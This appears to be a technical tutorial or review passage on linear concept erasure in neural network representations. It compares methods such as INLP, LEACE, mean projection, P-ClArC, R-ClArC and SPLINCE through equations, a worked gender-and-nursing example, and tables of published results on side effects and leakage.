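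A frozen classifier cannot rescale its weights. In the example, it gives B a score of −0.4 after the orthogonal projection and 0.5 after the oblique one, so its prediction for B depends on the projection. Regularization also breaks the equivalence, because it penalizes large weights. After the oblique projection, a weight only 0.8 times as large gives the same predictions, and a squared penalty on it is 0.64 times as large, so training produces different predictions.

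If the classifier is refitted without regularization, its predictions depend on which direction is erased but not on the plane the samples are projected onto. Mean projection, LEACE and SPLICE (also called SPLINCE, the method Holstege and colleagues built to preserve a chosen feature) erase the same direction for a two-class concept, so they give the same predictions. INLP can still give different ones because it usually erases other directions as well. If the classifier is frozen or regularized, the plane also matters. Holstege and colleagues point out that a language model's output layer usually stays frozen because refitting it takes too much computation or data.

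### What a refitted classifier can still reveal

A company that erases gender before refitting presumably wants the new classifier's answers to be independent of gender. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, examine whether linear guardedness ensures this. They find that it more or less does when the classifier has two possible answers, but may not when it has more.

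Take the two-answer case first, with equally many women and men, and suppose that no linear probe predicts gender from the erased vectors with accuracy above $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$. A linear classifier says yes to a share $p_1$ of the women and a share $p_0$ of the men. Anyone could use its answers to guess gender by guessing "woman" after each yes and "man" after each no, which is right with probability

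$$\tfrac12\,p_1 + \tfrac12\,(1 - p_0) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(p_1 - p_0).$$

This guess is a linear probe, so $p_1 - p_0$ is at most $2\varepsilon$. Swapping the two guesses gives the same bound on $p_0 - p_1$. The bound holds however unevenly women and men are spread across the professions, but it requires guardedness in terms of accuracy, which equal class means do not guarantee.

The argument fails for a classifier with four answers. Suppose four equally large clusters lie in the four quadrants of a plane, with the concept present in the upper right and lower left and absent in the other two. Both class means lie at the origin, so a trained linear probe predicts the concept no better than chance. But a classifier with the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) identifies each sample's quadrant, which reveals whether the concept is present. It can do this because choosing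 the highest of four linear scores is a nonlinear operation.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT's representations of the biographies after erasing gender with R-LACE. For 15 random pairs of professions, classifiers trained to tell the two professions apart revealed little about gender. The researchers then trained classifiers solely to reveal gender through their answers. With two possible answers, these revealed somewhat more than the profession classifiers. With four to eight, they revealed gender almost completely.

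These worst-case classifiers did not predict professions at all, so the result shows how much gender information could leak through a classifier's answers. An ordinary classifier for 28 occupations may leak far less. But its answers may still reveal gender even when a linear probe cannot recover it from the vectors, so one should also try to predict gender from the answers.

### Fitting the eraser and the classifier on the same data

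People often fit the projection on a whole dataset and then train and evaluate classifiers on that dataset. Johansson (2024), in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, shows that this distorts the evaluation. Mean projection makes the two class means of the dataset exactly equal. Suppose one now sets aside a single sample and computes the means again from the rest. The mean of that sample's own class moves away from it, while the other class's mean stays put:

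$$\mu_0' = \mu_0 - \frac{x_i - \mu_0}{n_0 - 1},$$

where $n_0$ is the number of samples in the class. The sample is now closer to the wrong mean. If ten samples average 0 on some axis and one of them sits at 9, the other nine average −1, so a classifier that picks the nearer mean assigns the sample at 9 to the other class, whose mean is still 0. In this test the classifier gets every sample wrong, apart from any that coincide exactly with their class mean.

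Johansson found the same tendency with INLP on product reviews labelled positive or negative. When he cross-validated classifiers that predicted the erased label, their accuracy fell far below chance, and it soon reached zero when the representation was word counts. Samples tended to lie next to samples of the opposite class. An algorithm that divides the data into two groups of mutually *dissimilar* samples could often recover the original labels perfectly, especially when there were many more features than samples. This worked even for random vectors with random labels, where the projection had added all the information about the labels.

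A probe accuracy well below chance is a warning sign, and a dataset published after erasure to protect a private attribute may still reveal that attribute. If there are enough data, a simple remedy is to fit the projection on samples that are not used in the rest of the analysis.

### What to measure

The obvious starting point is to compare overall accuracy on held-out data before and after erasure, but new mistakes in one group can cancel out corrections in another. It therefore helps to also report accuracy for every combination of task label and concept, such as male nurses and female surgeons, and the lowest of these accuracies (the worst-group accuracy).

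Another useful measure is the share of samples whose prediction changes after the projection, which can be computed without correct labels. A changed prediction on a sample that doesn't contain the concept is a side effect, even if the new prediction is correct.

Flips still miss changes that stop short of the threshold. Read the score in the running example as log-odds, so that A's probability of a yes falls from 0.88 to 0.09. C keeps its answer of no, but its probability of a yes falls from 0.27 to 0.09. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output distributions $p$ before and $p'$ after the edit,

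$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{p'(y)},$$

picks up both changes. It is about 1.77 for A and 0.14 for C. For a language model that spreads its probability over thousands of words, this measure is more informative than accuracy on the single correct word.

The last item is a control. Deleting any part of a vector may harm the classifier, so the effect of erasing the concept must be compared with the effect of erasing an arbitrary part.

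### Amnesic probing and its controls

The usual version of this control comes from the amnesic probing experiments on BERT. Elazar and colleagues erased each property with INLP and also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They took a property to matter only if erasing it did more damage than removing the random directions.

They added a second control to test whether erasure had also removed features that merely correlate with the property. They attached the correct label of the property to each erased vector, as a short trainable vector, and fine-tuned the output layer. If word prediction recovered, losing the label was enough to explain the damage. It recovered fully for coarse part of speech but only to 74 per cent for syntactic dependencies (the grammatical role of each word), compared with 94 per cent before erasure. INLP had removed 738 directions from a 768-dimensional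 vector to erase the dependencies, so it had evidently removed other information too.

Erasure again affected some groups more than others. In a version where BERT had to guess hidden words from their context, erasing coarse part of speech reduced its accuracy on conjunctions from 78 to 4 per cent, while erasing random directions reduced it only to 73 per cent. Accuracy on nouns fell much less, from 43 to 34 per cent. After the edit, BERT put more content words where function words belonged, for example "rotate" instead of "and". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the edit and 3,982 times after it.

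In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three of the six properties and added the two newer erasers. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy in per cent, first after erasing the property and then after removing the same number of random directions. Without any edit, accuracy was 94%.

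| Property | INLP, original study | INLP, repeated | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency (41 classes) | 7 / 12 | 9 / 5 | 79 / 94 | 87 / 94 |
| Fine part of speech (45 classes) | 12 / 56 | 15 / 5 | 65 / 94 | 71 / 94 |
| Coarse part of speech (12 classes) | 62 / 90 | 73 / 90 | 87 / 94 | 90 / 94 |

Mean projection and LEACE needed to remove only one direction per class, and removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect on accuracy. Erasing a property with either method always did more damage than removing random directions. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues supplied the correct labels, accuracy returned to about 97 per cent for all three properties, whereas after INLP it returned to only 87 per cent for dependencies and 92 per cent for fine part of speech. They conclude that results from the newer erasers support a link between the property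 and BERT's behaviour, while results from INLP do not. INLP probably caused most of the damage in the original study, since erasing coarse part of speech lowers accuracy by only 4 percentage points with LEACE, compared with 32 with INLP.

However, the failed controls in the repeated INLP column need careful interpretation. For dependencies, INLP used 779 directions, and removing 779 random directions from a 768-dimensional space deletes everything, leaving BERT with the same vector for every word. INLP's directions overlap much more. In the version with hidden words, removing 738 of them reduced the number of independent dimensions in the data by only 425. The erased vectors in that version had an average cosine similarity of 0.50 with the originals, compared with 0.19 after random removal. The control therefore removed much more than the edit it was meant to match, so its larger damage is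 little evidence of whether BERT uses dependencies. A fairer control would remove as many dimensions from the data as INLP actually does.

The repeated study was limited to single runs on one model. After mean projection or LEACE, a probe could still predict dependencies and fine-grained part of speech slightly better than always guessing the most common class.

Deleting a few directions from a space with hundreds of dimensions may have no visible effect. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) instead uses *mnestic* probing, which deletes everything except the directions that a probe has selected. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Restoring directions that predict the correct answer raised the classifier's accuracy much faster than restoring random ones. Directions for monotonicity, a logical property of the context that determines whether a more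 general or more specific word can replace the original, had no clear advantage over random ones.

### Why a drop in accuracy does not show that the model used the concept

The running example would pass both controls from amnesic probing, even though its classifier ignores gender. If the same classifier worked in a space with 768 dimensions, a random direction would typically have a component of about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.04$ along the classifier's weights, while $v$ has 0.6. Erasing $v$ would therefore do far more damage than erasing a random direction.

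Supplying the correct gender labels would then let a refitted classifier recover the original answers. Projection made A and C identical, but A is a woman's biography and C is not, so the label can separate them again. For example, the classifier could score each biography by subtracting 1 from its coordinate along (−0.6, 0.8) and adding 2 if the biography is a woman's. A and B would then get positive scores and C a negative one, as they did originally. The label substitutes for the clinical vocabulary that the projection removed. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that their control may miss the loss of other properties when the label lets the model compensate for it, and they urge caution about causal interpretations.

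A drop in accuracy thus shows that the frozen classifier depends on something in the deleted direction, which could be the concept itself or a correlated feature. Better erasers such as mean projection and LEACE don't settle which, because they also have to remove the part of the difference between the class means that comes from correlated features.

Direct measurements of the side effects can narrow down the explanations. Canby and colleagues use *validation probes*, which they train on separate data in which the target property and another property are statistically independent, so that a probe for one has no reason to rely on the other. They score how completely an edit removes a property with $k$ possible values as

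$$1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the total variation distance between the probe's output and equal probabilities for all values. If a two-value probe still gives 90 per cent to one value, then $\delta = 0.4$ and the score is 0.2. A similar score, called selectivity, measures how little the probe for the other property changes its output. If accuracy drops while selectivity is low, damage to the other property is a live explanation. But the check only covers properties that somebody thought to label.

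The scores also help prevent the opposite mistake of concluding from a small drop that the model does not use the concept. A small effect can come from an edit that left much of the concept in place. In the experiments by Canby and colleagues, the more complete and reliable interventions changed BERT's behaviour more, and no method was reliable at every layer.

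## Keeping samples without the concept unchanged

The measurements so far show how much a classifier's predictions change, but not how much they should change. Ideally, erasing a concept would change neither the prediction nor the representation for samples without it, such as medical notes that do not mention an erased symptom. If the representation stays the same, the predictions of any other classifier that uses it will also stay the same.

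### A definition and its gaps

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, give a formal version of this requirement. They study sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden representation as a long list of features of which only a few are active at once, and ask whether editing these features is more precise than editing the original neurons. Let $M(x)$ be the concept that a model assigns to an input, such as "noun" for a word, and let $M'$ be the model after someone has erased the concept $c$. Erasure is ideal if

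$$M'(x) \neq M(x)\ \text{ when } M(x) = c, \qquad M'(x) = M(x)\ \text{ when } M(x) \neq c.$$

Words that the model used to call nouns must get another label, and all other words must keep theirs.

The definition works when the concept is one of the labels the model can output. The classifier in the running example outputs only "nurse" or "not a nurse", so $M(x)$ never equals the concept $c$, "woman". The second condition then applies to every sample, and an edit that does nothing counts as ideal. Replacing "$M(x) = c$" with "the concept is present in $x$" does not help, because the first condition would then require every woman's prediction to change, even though this classifier does not use gender. The definition also compares only final labels, so a patient's estimated risk could rise from 5 to 45 per cent without violating it.

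For a concept that is not itself the predicted label, write $h(x)$ for the hidden representation, $e$ for the edit and $f$ for the downstream classifier. The requirement is that, for every input $x$ without the concept,

$$f(e(h(x))) = f(h(x)), \quad\text{and ideally}\quad e(h(x)) = h(x).$$

Keeping samples without the concept unchanged leaves open what should happen to samples with the concept, which depends on their counterfactual counterparts. Doing nothing also meets this requirement, so a report on preservation needs a measure of removal too. Fereidouni and colleagues combine removal and preservation in one score, the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the other concepts. But drops of 60 and 30 points give the same score as drops of 30 and 0, so it is better to look at both numbers.

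### Three reference points

An orthogonal projection moves a sample $x$ by $|v\cdot x - c|$, where $v$ is the unit vector along the concept direction and $c$ is the value of $v\cdot x$ after projection. Projecting to the origin ($c = 0$) therefore leaves samples without the concept unchanged only if their component along $v$ is already zero. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that this assumption is unjustified, because typical representations often lie far from the origin and networks typically show some level of most behaviours. They instead use the mean of the samples without the behaviour as the reference point.

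In the running example, the typical concept-free sample C has a coordinate of 2.2 along $v$. The table shows the frozen classifier's scores for three choices of $c$, where a positive score means "nurse".

| Sample | No edit | Origin ($c = 0$) | Mean of all samples ($c = 4.7$) | Concept-free mean ($c = 2.2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, typical with the concept | 2 | −2.32 | 0.5 | −1 |
| B, counterfactual of A | 2 | −0.4 | 2.42 | 0.92 |
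| C, typical concept-free | −1 | −2.32 | 0.5 | −1 |

If the projection uses the origin as its reference point, B's answer changes from yes to no. If it uses the mean of all samples, as LEACE does, C's answer changes from no to yes. That mean lies halfway between the classes, so C moves halfway towards the samples with the concept.

The concept-free mean leaves C exactly where it was. B keeps its answer but loses more than half of its score. Its rich clinical vocabulary raises its coordinate along $v$ to 4.0, and the projection removes the excess over 2.2 as if it came from the concept. (A also ends up with the wrong answer, on the same point as C.)

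This holds beyond the example. Let $\mu_0$ be the mean of the concept-free samples. Their average squared displacement is

$$E\big[(v\cdot x - c)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(v\cdot x) + (v\cdot\mu_0 - c)^2,$$

where the expectation and the variance run over concept-free samples only. Choosing $c = v\cdot\mu_0$ makes the second term zero, so by this measure no other reference point disturbs these samples less. The first term does not depend on $c$. If the samples scatter with variance 4 on the first coordinate and 1 on the second, as in the earlier version of the example, the variance along $v$ is 2.92 and the root-mean-square displacement is still 1.7. A projection that runs on every input can leave all concept-free samples unchanged only if they all have the same coordinate along $v$.

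In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) found that projecting from the origin at the last layer of language models changed ordinary answers, and that moving the reference point to the concept-free mean still changed many of them in some models.

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) switched off individual units in image classifiers by fixing their activations at a constant. Using zero did significantly less damage than using the units' average activations over the training set, probably because a unit often outputs zero anyway when the feature it detects is absent. But the experiment used individual units and a mean over all images, so it doesn't show whether zero is better than the mean of samples without the concept when editing along a learned direction.

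### Projecting to the mean of clean images

Image classifiers often rely on artefacts, such as a watermark that happens to appear in many training photographs of one class. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, developed a projection to remove this reliance without retraining. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.) Their method is called P-ClArC, short for projective class artifact compensation:

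1. Collect images with and without the artefact and compute their representations at one layer.
2. Train a linear support vector machine to separate the two groups, and scale its weight vector to length one to get $v$.
3. Compute the mean $z$ of the artefact-free representations and set $c = v\cdot z$.
4. Insert the orthogonal projection to $c$ after that layer and leave the rest of the network as it was.

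Anders and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the strong assumption that the network encodes everything except the artefact in directions perpendicular to $v$. If this holds, artefact-free images would all have nearly the same coordinate along $v$, and the projection would hardly move them.

For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and constant $b$, one can build the projection into the classifier itself:

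$$w' = w - v\,(w\cdot v), \qquad b' = b + (w\cdot v)\,c.$$

In the running example, this turns the weights (0, 1) into (−0.48, 0.64) and the constant −2 into −0.68. The original classifier gave no weight to gender cues, but the new one subtracts 0.48 per unit. Men's biographies also vary in these cues, for instance when a man has worked for a women's organisation, so a man's score can now change even if his clinical vocabulary is exactly average.

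The first results on clean images looked good. Anders and colleagues applied P-ClArC to VGG16, a standard image network, and tested it on 100 ImageNet classes. They give detailed measurements for two artefacts, a laptop lid that recurred in pictures of laptops and a mannequin head that recurred in pictures of stoles. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, and the average class scores, on a scale from −1 to 1, changed by at most 0.03.

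To test removal, the researchers added the artefact direction to every representation. At one layer this lowered the average score of the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48, and the projection raised it back to 0.87. This test is easy to pass because the projection deletes exactly the vector they had added. They therefore also inspected heatmaps of naturally occurring artefacts, where the result depended on the layer. For the rounded corners of some stole pictures, the projection reduced the influence of the corners at an early layer, but at a later layer it mainly reduced the influence of the stole.

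### Projecting only when the concept is present

In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) tested P-ClArC's assumption that clean images have nearly identical coordinates along the artefact direction. They plotted the coordinates of 500 random clean images in a ResNet18 and found that they varied considerably. Among photographs of skin lesions, for example, images with pale skin or white patches had high coordinates along the direction for light reflections, and both features might matter for a diagnosis.

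Their remedy, R-ClArC (the R stands for "reactive"), first decides whether an input needs the edit:

$$x' = \begin{cases} x - v\,(v\cdot x - c) & \text{if the condition holds,}\\ x & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The projection can be applied only when a separate detector finds the artefact, or only when the network predicts a class for which the artefact is a misleading cue. For example, a network may have learned to recognise horses partly by the striped hurdles in the background. Erasing the direction for stripes in every image would also damage the network's representation of the stripes that identify zebras. Projecting only when the network predicts "horse" avoids this. The two conditions can also be combined.

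Bareeva and colleagues tested the method on three sets of images. In the first, they added a green box to a third of the training pictures of one class of computer-generated birds and relabelled those pictures as the other class, so that the network learned to predict "class 1" whenever the box was present. The second set had ten classes of birds, and half of the training pictures of class 0 contained one to ten telltale background objects. The third consisted of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in which plasters, pen marks and reflections correlated with particular diagnoses. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy on clean images, followed by that on images with an artefact.

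| Images | Network | No edit | Always project | Project on detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, green box | ResNet18 | 98.8 / 12.1 | 40.1 / 100.0 | 97.6 / 97.0 |
| | VGG16 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 59.9 / 0.0 | 95.2 / 3.0 |
| | EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4 / 6.1 | 91.6 / 3.0 | 99.4 / 3.0 |
| Birds, ten objects | ResNet18 | 93.3 / 100.0 | 3.6 / 100.0 | 92.6 / 100.0 |
| | VGG16 | 91.8 / 97.0 | 4.6 / 100.0 | 87.6 / 100.0 |
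| | EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6 / 97.0 | 10.7 / 0.0 | 82.9 / 1.5 |
| Skin lesions | ResNet18 | 83.3 / 80.4 | 61.0 / 80.4 | 83.0 / 82.1 |
| | VGG16 | 79.5 / 78.6 | 63.8 / 76.8 | 79.2 / 82.1 |
| | EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 / 83.9 | 51.5 / 60.7 | 83.5 / 60.7 |

Projecting every image greatly reduced accuracy on the clean ones. With ten directions removed, two of the networks did worse than random guessing among ten classes. The changes on ImageNet were much smaller, but the two studies differ in the layer edited, the number of artefacts and how strongly the networks relied on them, so it is hard to say which difference matters most.

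Projecting only when the artefact was detected restored most of the clean accuracy in every row, but it is less clear that the edit removed the artefact's influence. The one convincing success is ResNet18 on the green-box birds, with about 97 per cent accuracy on images with and without the box. When the projection ran on every image, that network reached 100 per cent on pictures with the box, but mainly because it tended to predict class 0 for every image, which is correct for those pictures. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the box still caused misclassifications under both versions of the edit. In the ten-object set, all pictures with telltale objects belong to class 0, so a network that relies entirely on the objects classifies them correctly.

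On the green-box birds, the class condition triggered the edit for every picture that the network assigned to class 1. Genuine class 1 birds also met this condition, so ResNet18's clean accuracy was still only 40.1 per cent.

### Partial edits and better directions

Other methods avoid an all-or-nothing decision. SpuFix, which *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes in an overview of such methods, sets an upper limit instead of using a detector. It looks at the activation along the unwanted direction and replaces any positive value with zero, while negative values stay as they are. The same idea with a general ceiling $c$ is

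$$x' = x - v\,\max(v\cdot x - c,\ 0).$$

A ceiling barely moves a sample just above it, whereas a detector can move one sample a long way and leave a nearly identical one unchanged. In the running example, a ceiling of 4.7 leaves B and C unchanged and reduces A's score from 2 to 0.5, so all three answers stay the same. But A's coordinate stays well above the concept-free average, so much of the concept remains. A ceiling of 2.2 removes more of the concept but lowers B's score to 0.92 again.

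For every neuron, Fereidouni and colleagues estimate the probability $\pi$ that its current activation comes from the target concept and not from one of the others. They multiply the activation by $1 - \pi$, so activations more likely to come from the target concept are reduced more. They compared this gradual edit with setting the most relevant neurons to zero. On the original neurons of the language model Gemma-2-2B, the gradual edit was more selective on three of five datasets and less selective on two. It raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 0.08 to 0.57, while zeroing raised it by 11 to 24. The method edits single neurons, so these results are only indirect evidence about projections, but they suggest that general damage depends a lot on how many activations an edit changes unnecessarily.

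A more accurate concept direction also helps keep samples without the concept unchanged. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) tested this by adding a timestamp to 40 per cent of the training photographs of blonde people and 0.5 per cent of the others. P-ClArC with an ordinary concept direction made the classifier more robust to the timestamp, but significantly reduced its accuracy on clean photographs. The loss was smaller with a direction adjusted to be perpendicular to those of other concepts.

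### What detection errors cost

If the detector wrongly flags a concept-free sample, the edit moves that sample by $|v\cdot x - c|$, just as an unconditional projection would. The concept remains fully intact in any sample the detector misses.

When the concept is rare, false alarms can easily outnumber correct detections. Suppose 200 of 10,000 medical notes mention a symptom, and a detector flags 95 per cent of these but also 5 per cent of the rest. The edit then runs on 190 notes with the symptom and 490 without it, so 72 per cent of the edited notes should have stayed as they were. Conditional projection still helps, because the other 9,310 symptom-free notes keep their exact representations.

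Erasing several concepts makes the problem worse, since each one needs its own detector. In Bareeva and colleagues' experiment with ten objects, the detectors were between 88.6 and 97.5 per cent accurate on held-out images. If each of ten detectors wrongly flagged 6 per cent of clean images, independently of the others, 46 per cent of clean images would be edited at least once. This may be why VGG16 lost about four points of clean accuracy in that experiment. The loss disappeared when they applied a projection only if its detector flagged the image and the network predicted class 0.

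The clean samples that a detector wrongly flags also tend to be the ones that a projection moves furthest. They resemble the concept, such as lesions on pale skin, and often have unusually high coordinates along $v$.

The harm from missed detections is clearest when every input contains the concept. Bareeva and colleagues pasted a reflection onto every test photograph of a skin lesion. VGG16's accuracy was 20.1 per cent without an edit, 56.8 per cent when they always projected, 47.7 per cent with the class condition, and 27.6 per cent when they projected only on detection. The detector had been 93.4 per cent accurate on held-out images, but it was trained on natural reflections, and the pasted ones may have differed from those.

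A good detector may also trigger edits too often if its threshold is wrong. *Artifact removal improves electrodermal waveforms but not downstream classification* (2026) describes such a case in skin-conductance recordings, where the edit changes the signal itself and not a hidden representation. The detector ranked clean and corrupted stretches well, with a median area under the curve of 0.94, but its probabilities were about three times too high. Cleaning altered the features of all the time windows that needed no change, which made up 57.4 per cent of the total. It made the waveforms more accurate but did not improve classification.

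### How a conditional edit can reveal the concept

An unconditional projection gives every sample the same coordinate along $v$. A conditional projection sets the coordinate to $c$ only for the samples that the detector flags, and the others keep their varied values. Anyone who knows $v$ and $c$ can therefore tell which samples were flagged by checking whether their coordinate is exactly $c$. The more accurate the detector is, the more reliably this check identifies the samples that had the concept. Capping the coordinate has the same effect, because all samples above the cap end up exactly on it.

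A linear probe may miss concept information that remains when only the samples with the concept are projected. Suppose the detector in the running example makes no mistakes. The projection moves the mean of the samples with the concept from (6, 4) to (2, 1), which is the mean of the untouched concept-free samples. The class means are now equal, so the representations are linearly guarded. But a nonlinear probe that tests whether the coordinate lies in a narrow band around 2.2 can still tell the classes apart almost perfectly. If the detector does make mistakes, the class means usually differ as well, because missed samples keep their high coordinates and false alarms lower the coordinates of some concept-free samples.

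The classifier's answers can also reveal the concept. With an accurate detector, B and C keep their representations and their scores of 2 and −1, as required. A moves to (2, 1), and its score falls to −1. A and B, a woman and a man with the same clinical vocabulary, had equal scores before the edit. Their scores now differ by 3, compared with 1.92 after an unconditional projection, and the classifier labels only the man a nurse.

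Conditional projection therefore suits a hospital that wants to protect its predictions for patients without a symptom. It is a poor choice for a company that wants to hide job applicants' gender, and the company would also have to infer each applicant's gender to decide whether to erase it.

### Measuring the effect on concept-free samples

The measurements should use held-out samples that people have labelled as concept-free. The detector's output can't replace these labels, because the detector leaves unchanged every sample it classifies as concept-free, and the test would miss all false alarms.

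The edit displaces each sample by $|v\cdot x - c|$, and the median and a high percentile, such as the 95th, summarize this displacement well. The average of the signed value $v\cdot x - c$ does not measure displacement, because projecting to the concept-free mean makes it zero (at least on the data used to compute that mean) however far individual samples move. The displacement can be compared with the distance between the class means before the edit. In the running example this distance is 5, so the root-mean-square displacement of 1.7 is about a third of it. For a conditional edit, it also helps to report the false alarm rate and the displacement of the falsely flagged samples alone.

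The **flip rate** is the share of samples whose predicted label changes after the edit. It is best split into predictions the edit corrected and predictions it made wrong. *Artifact removal improves electrodermal waveforms but not downstream classification* points out that, for a yes-or-no prediction, the change in accuracy is the share of the first kind minus the share of the second, so accuracy can stay the same even when many predictions change in each direction.

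**Accuracy by subgroup.** Measuring accuracy on the concept-free samples separately by true label, and by any feature that correlates with the concept, can reveal damage that overall figures hide. In the running example, suppose the concept-free samples have bell-shaped scatter with variances 4 and 1, and the classifier labels all of them correctly before the edit. Projecting to the origin makes the classifier miss 91 per cent of the nurses, compared with 51 per cent for projecting to the concept-free mean. Yet projecting to the origin changes only 15 per cent of all predictions, compared with 20 per cent for the concept-free mean, because it makes the classifier label nearly everyone "not a nurse" and only 16 per cent of these people are nurses.

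Performance on small subgroups is also the hardest to measure. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, re-tested several methods for correcting image classifiers, including P-ClArC, with little data and very strong correlations between artefact and label. They point out that validation data often contain the same correlations as the training data, so average accuracy can stay high while a classifier fails on minority groups. Most of the methods needed group labels, which are rarely available, and an automatic method for finding the groups worked poorly when the groups were very unequal in size. There were also too few minority samples in the validation data to choose reliably between models and settings.

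The number of samples in each subgroup should therefore be reported next to its accuracy. If an edit changes none of the predictions for 30 male nurses, the true rate of changed predictions among male nurses could still be almost 10 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 1 per cent requires about 300 male nurses with no changed predictions.

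## Protecting other features that overlap with the direction

Projection to the concept-free mean reduced sample B's score by more than half because B's clinical vocabulary overlapped with the gender direction. Someone who knows beforehand that clinical vocabulary matters might want an edit that removes the concept direction but preserves the clinical vocabulary direction. Such an edit exists unless the two directions are parallel, but it distorts other features more as the directions get closer to parallel.

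### The price of overlap

Let $v$ be the unit vector to erase, $u$ the unit vector to keep, and $\rho = u\cdot v$ the cosine of the angle between them. Then $u$ splits into a part along $v$ and a part along some unit vector $s$ perpendicular to $v$:

$$u = \rho\,v + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;s.$$

Orthogonal projection deletes the part of $u$ along $v$. The remainder points along $s$ instead of $u$ and has squared length $1-\rho^2$, which is 0.36 at $\rho = 0.8$.

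To keep $u$ exactly, a linear map $P$ has to make up for the missing part. Samanta and colleagues derive how much stretching this takes. If $Pv = 0$ and $Pu = u$, applying $P$ to both sides of the equation gives

$$u = \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;Ps, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|Ps\| = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}.$$

Since $s$ has length one, $P$ lengthens it by this factor. The map $P = u\,s^{\top}/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ lengthens no vector by more, so the bound is exact.

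| Cosine $\rho$ | Squared length of $u$ left by orthogonal projection | Smallest possible stretch if $u$ stays intact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 1.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 7.1 |

The stretch also applies to anything else the representation has along $s$, including noise.

Settling for approximate erasure and approximate preservation doesn't help much when the overlap is large. Suppose $P$ changes $u$ by at most $\alpha$, leaves at most $\varepsilon$ of $v$, and stretches no vector by more than $K$. Samanta and colleagues show that

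$$\alpha + |\rho|\,\varepsilon \;\ge\; 1 - K\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

At $\rho = 0.99$, a map that erases $v$ completely and at most doubles the length of any vector must therefore change $u$ by at least 72 per cent of $u$'s length.

In the running example, $v = (0.8, 0.6)$ and the direction of clinical vocabulary is $u = (0, 1)$, so $\rho = 0.6$. The matrix

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ -0.75 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

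sends $(0.8, 0.6)$ to zero and $(0,1)$ to itself. Its largest stretch is the length of its second row, 1.25, which is exactly the bound.

With the concept-free mean C as the reference point, the edit is $x' = C + P(x - C)$. C stays at (2, 1), and B now stays at (2, 4) and keeps its full score of 2, whereas the orthogonal projection reduced it to 0.92. But B is a favorable case because it differs from C only in clinical vocabulary. Other concept-free samples also differ in gender cues, and the edit moves a sample that differs from C by $a$ units of these cues a distance of $1.25\,|a|$. With the scatter used before (variances 4 and 1), the edit therefore protects clinical vocabulary but raises the root-mean-square displacement of concept-free samples from 1.7 to 2.5.

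Sample A still lands on C and is misclassified. The matrix preserves the writing direction, so *adding* clinical vocabulary changes a vector as before, but it alters the reading direction: the frozen classifier now applies weights (−0.75, 1) to the original vector instead of (0, 1). For the classifier to give every sample the same score as before, up to a constant, its weights $w$ must satisfy $w\cdot Px = w\cdot x$ for every $x$. Since $Pv = 0$, setting $x = v$ gives $w\cdot v = 0$. So if a linear classifier gives any weight to $v$, every linear edit that deletes $v$ changes some of its scores, however much the edit stretches vectors.

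### Two features on one axis

At $\rho = \pm 1$ the two requirements contradict each other. Samanta and colleagues produced this case in small autoencoders that stored two features at opposite ends of one axis. Across 30 such networks, which compressed 16 features into four numbers, projecting one feature away raised the mean squared error in reconstructing the other from 0.020 to 0.046. LEACE did hardly better, raising it to 0.044, and a better estimate of the direction would not have helped because the two features shared an axis.

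Another method leaves the representation alone and trains only the output that detects the unwanted feature to stay near zero. The other feature's error did not change. Detection of the unwanted feature fell to chance, with an area under the curve of 0.504, but the representation still contained the information. Restoring a single number, that output's original constant term, brought the area back to 0.820, close to the 0.853 before the edit. The method is therefore a reasonable way to suppress the output, but it does not erase the concept from the representation.

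Networks can learn such an arrangement on their own. Samanta and colleagues trained 1,200 more autoencoders without fixing the geometry. The two features' directions ended up nearly opposite (cosine below −0.9) in 13 of 240 runs when the features occurred independently, and in 116 of 240 when they never occurred together. The comparison is partly confounded, because preventing the features from occurring together also made each of them rarer, and rates from networks with 2 to 16 hidden units can't be assumed to hold for large language models. Still, the results give some reason to check the cosine before promising to protect a feature.

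### SPLINCE: protecting the covariance with a label

In practice, one rarely knows the direction $u$ of the feature to protect, but a label for that feature, such as the person's profession, is easier to obtain. Holstege and colleagues' method, SPLINCE, uses such a label.

Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two class means, as before, and let $\gamma$ be the covariance of the representation with a two-valued label $y$, one number per coordinate. SPLINCE imposes two conditions on its matrix:

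$$P\delta = 0, \qquad P\gamma = \gamma.$$

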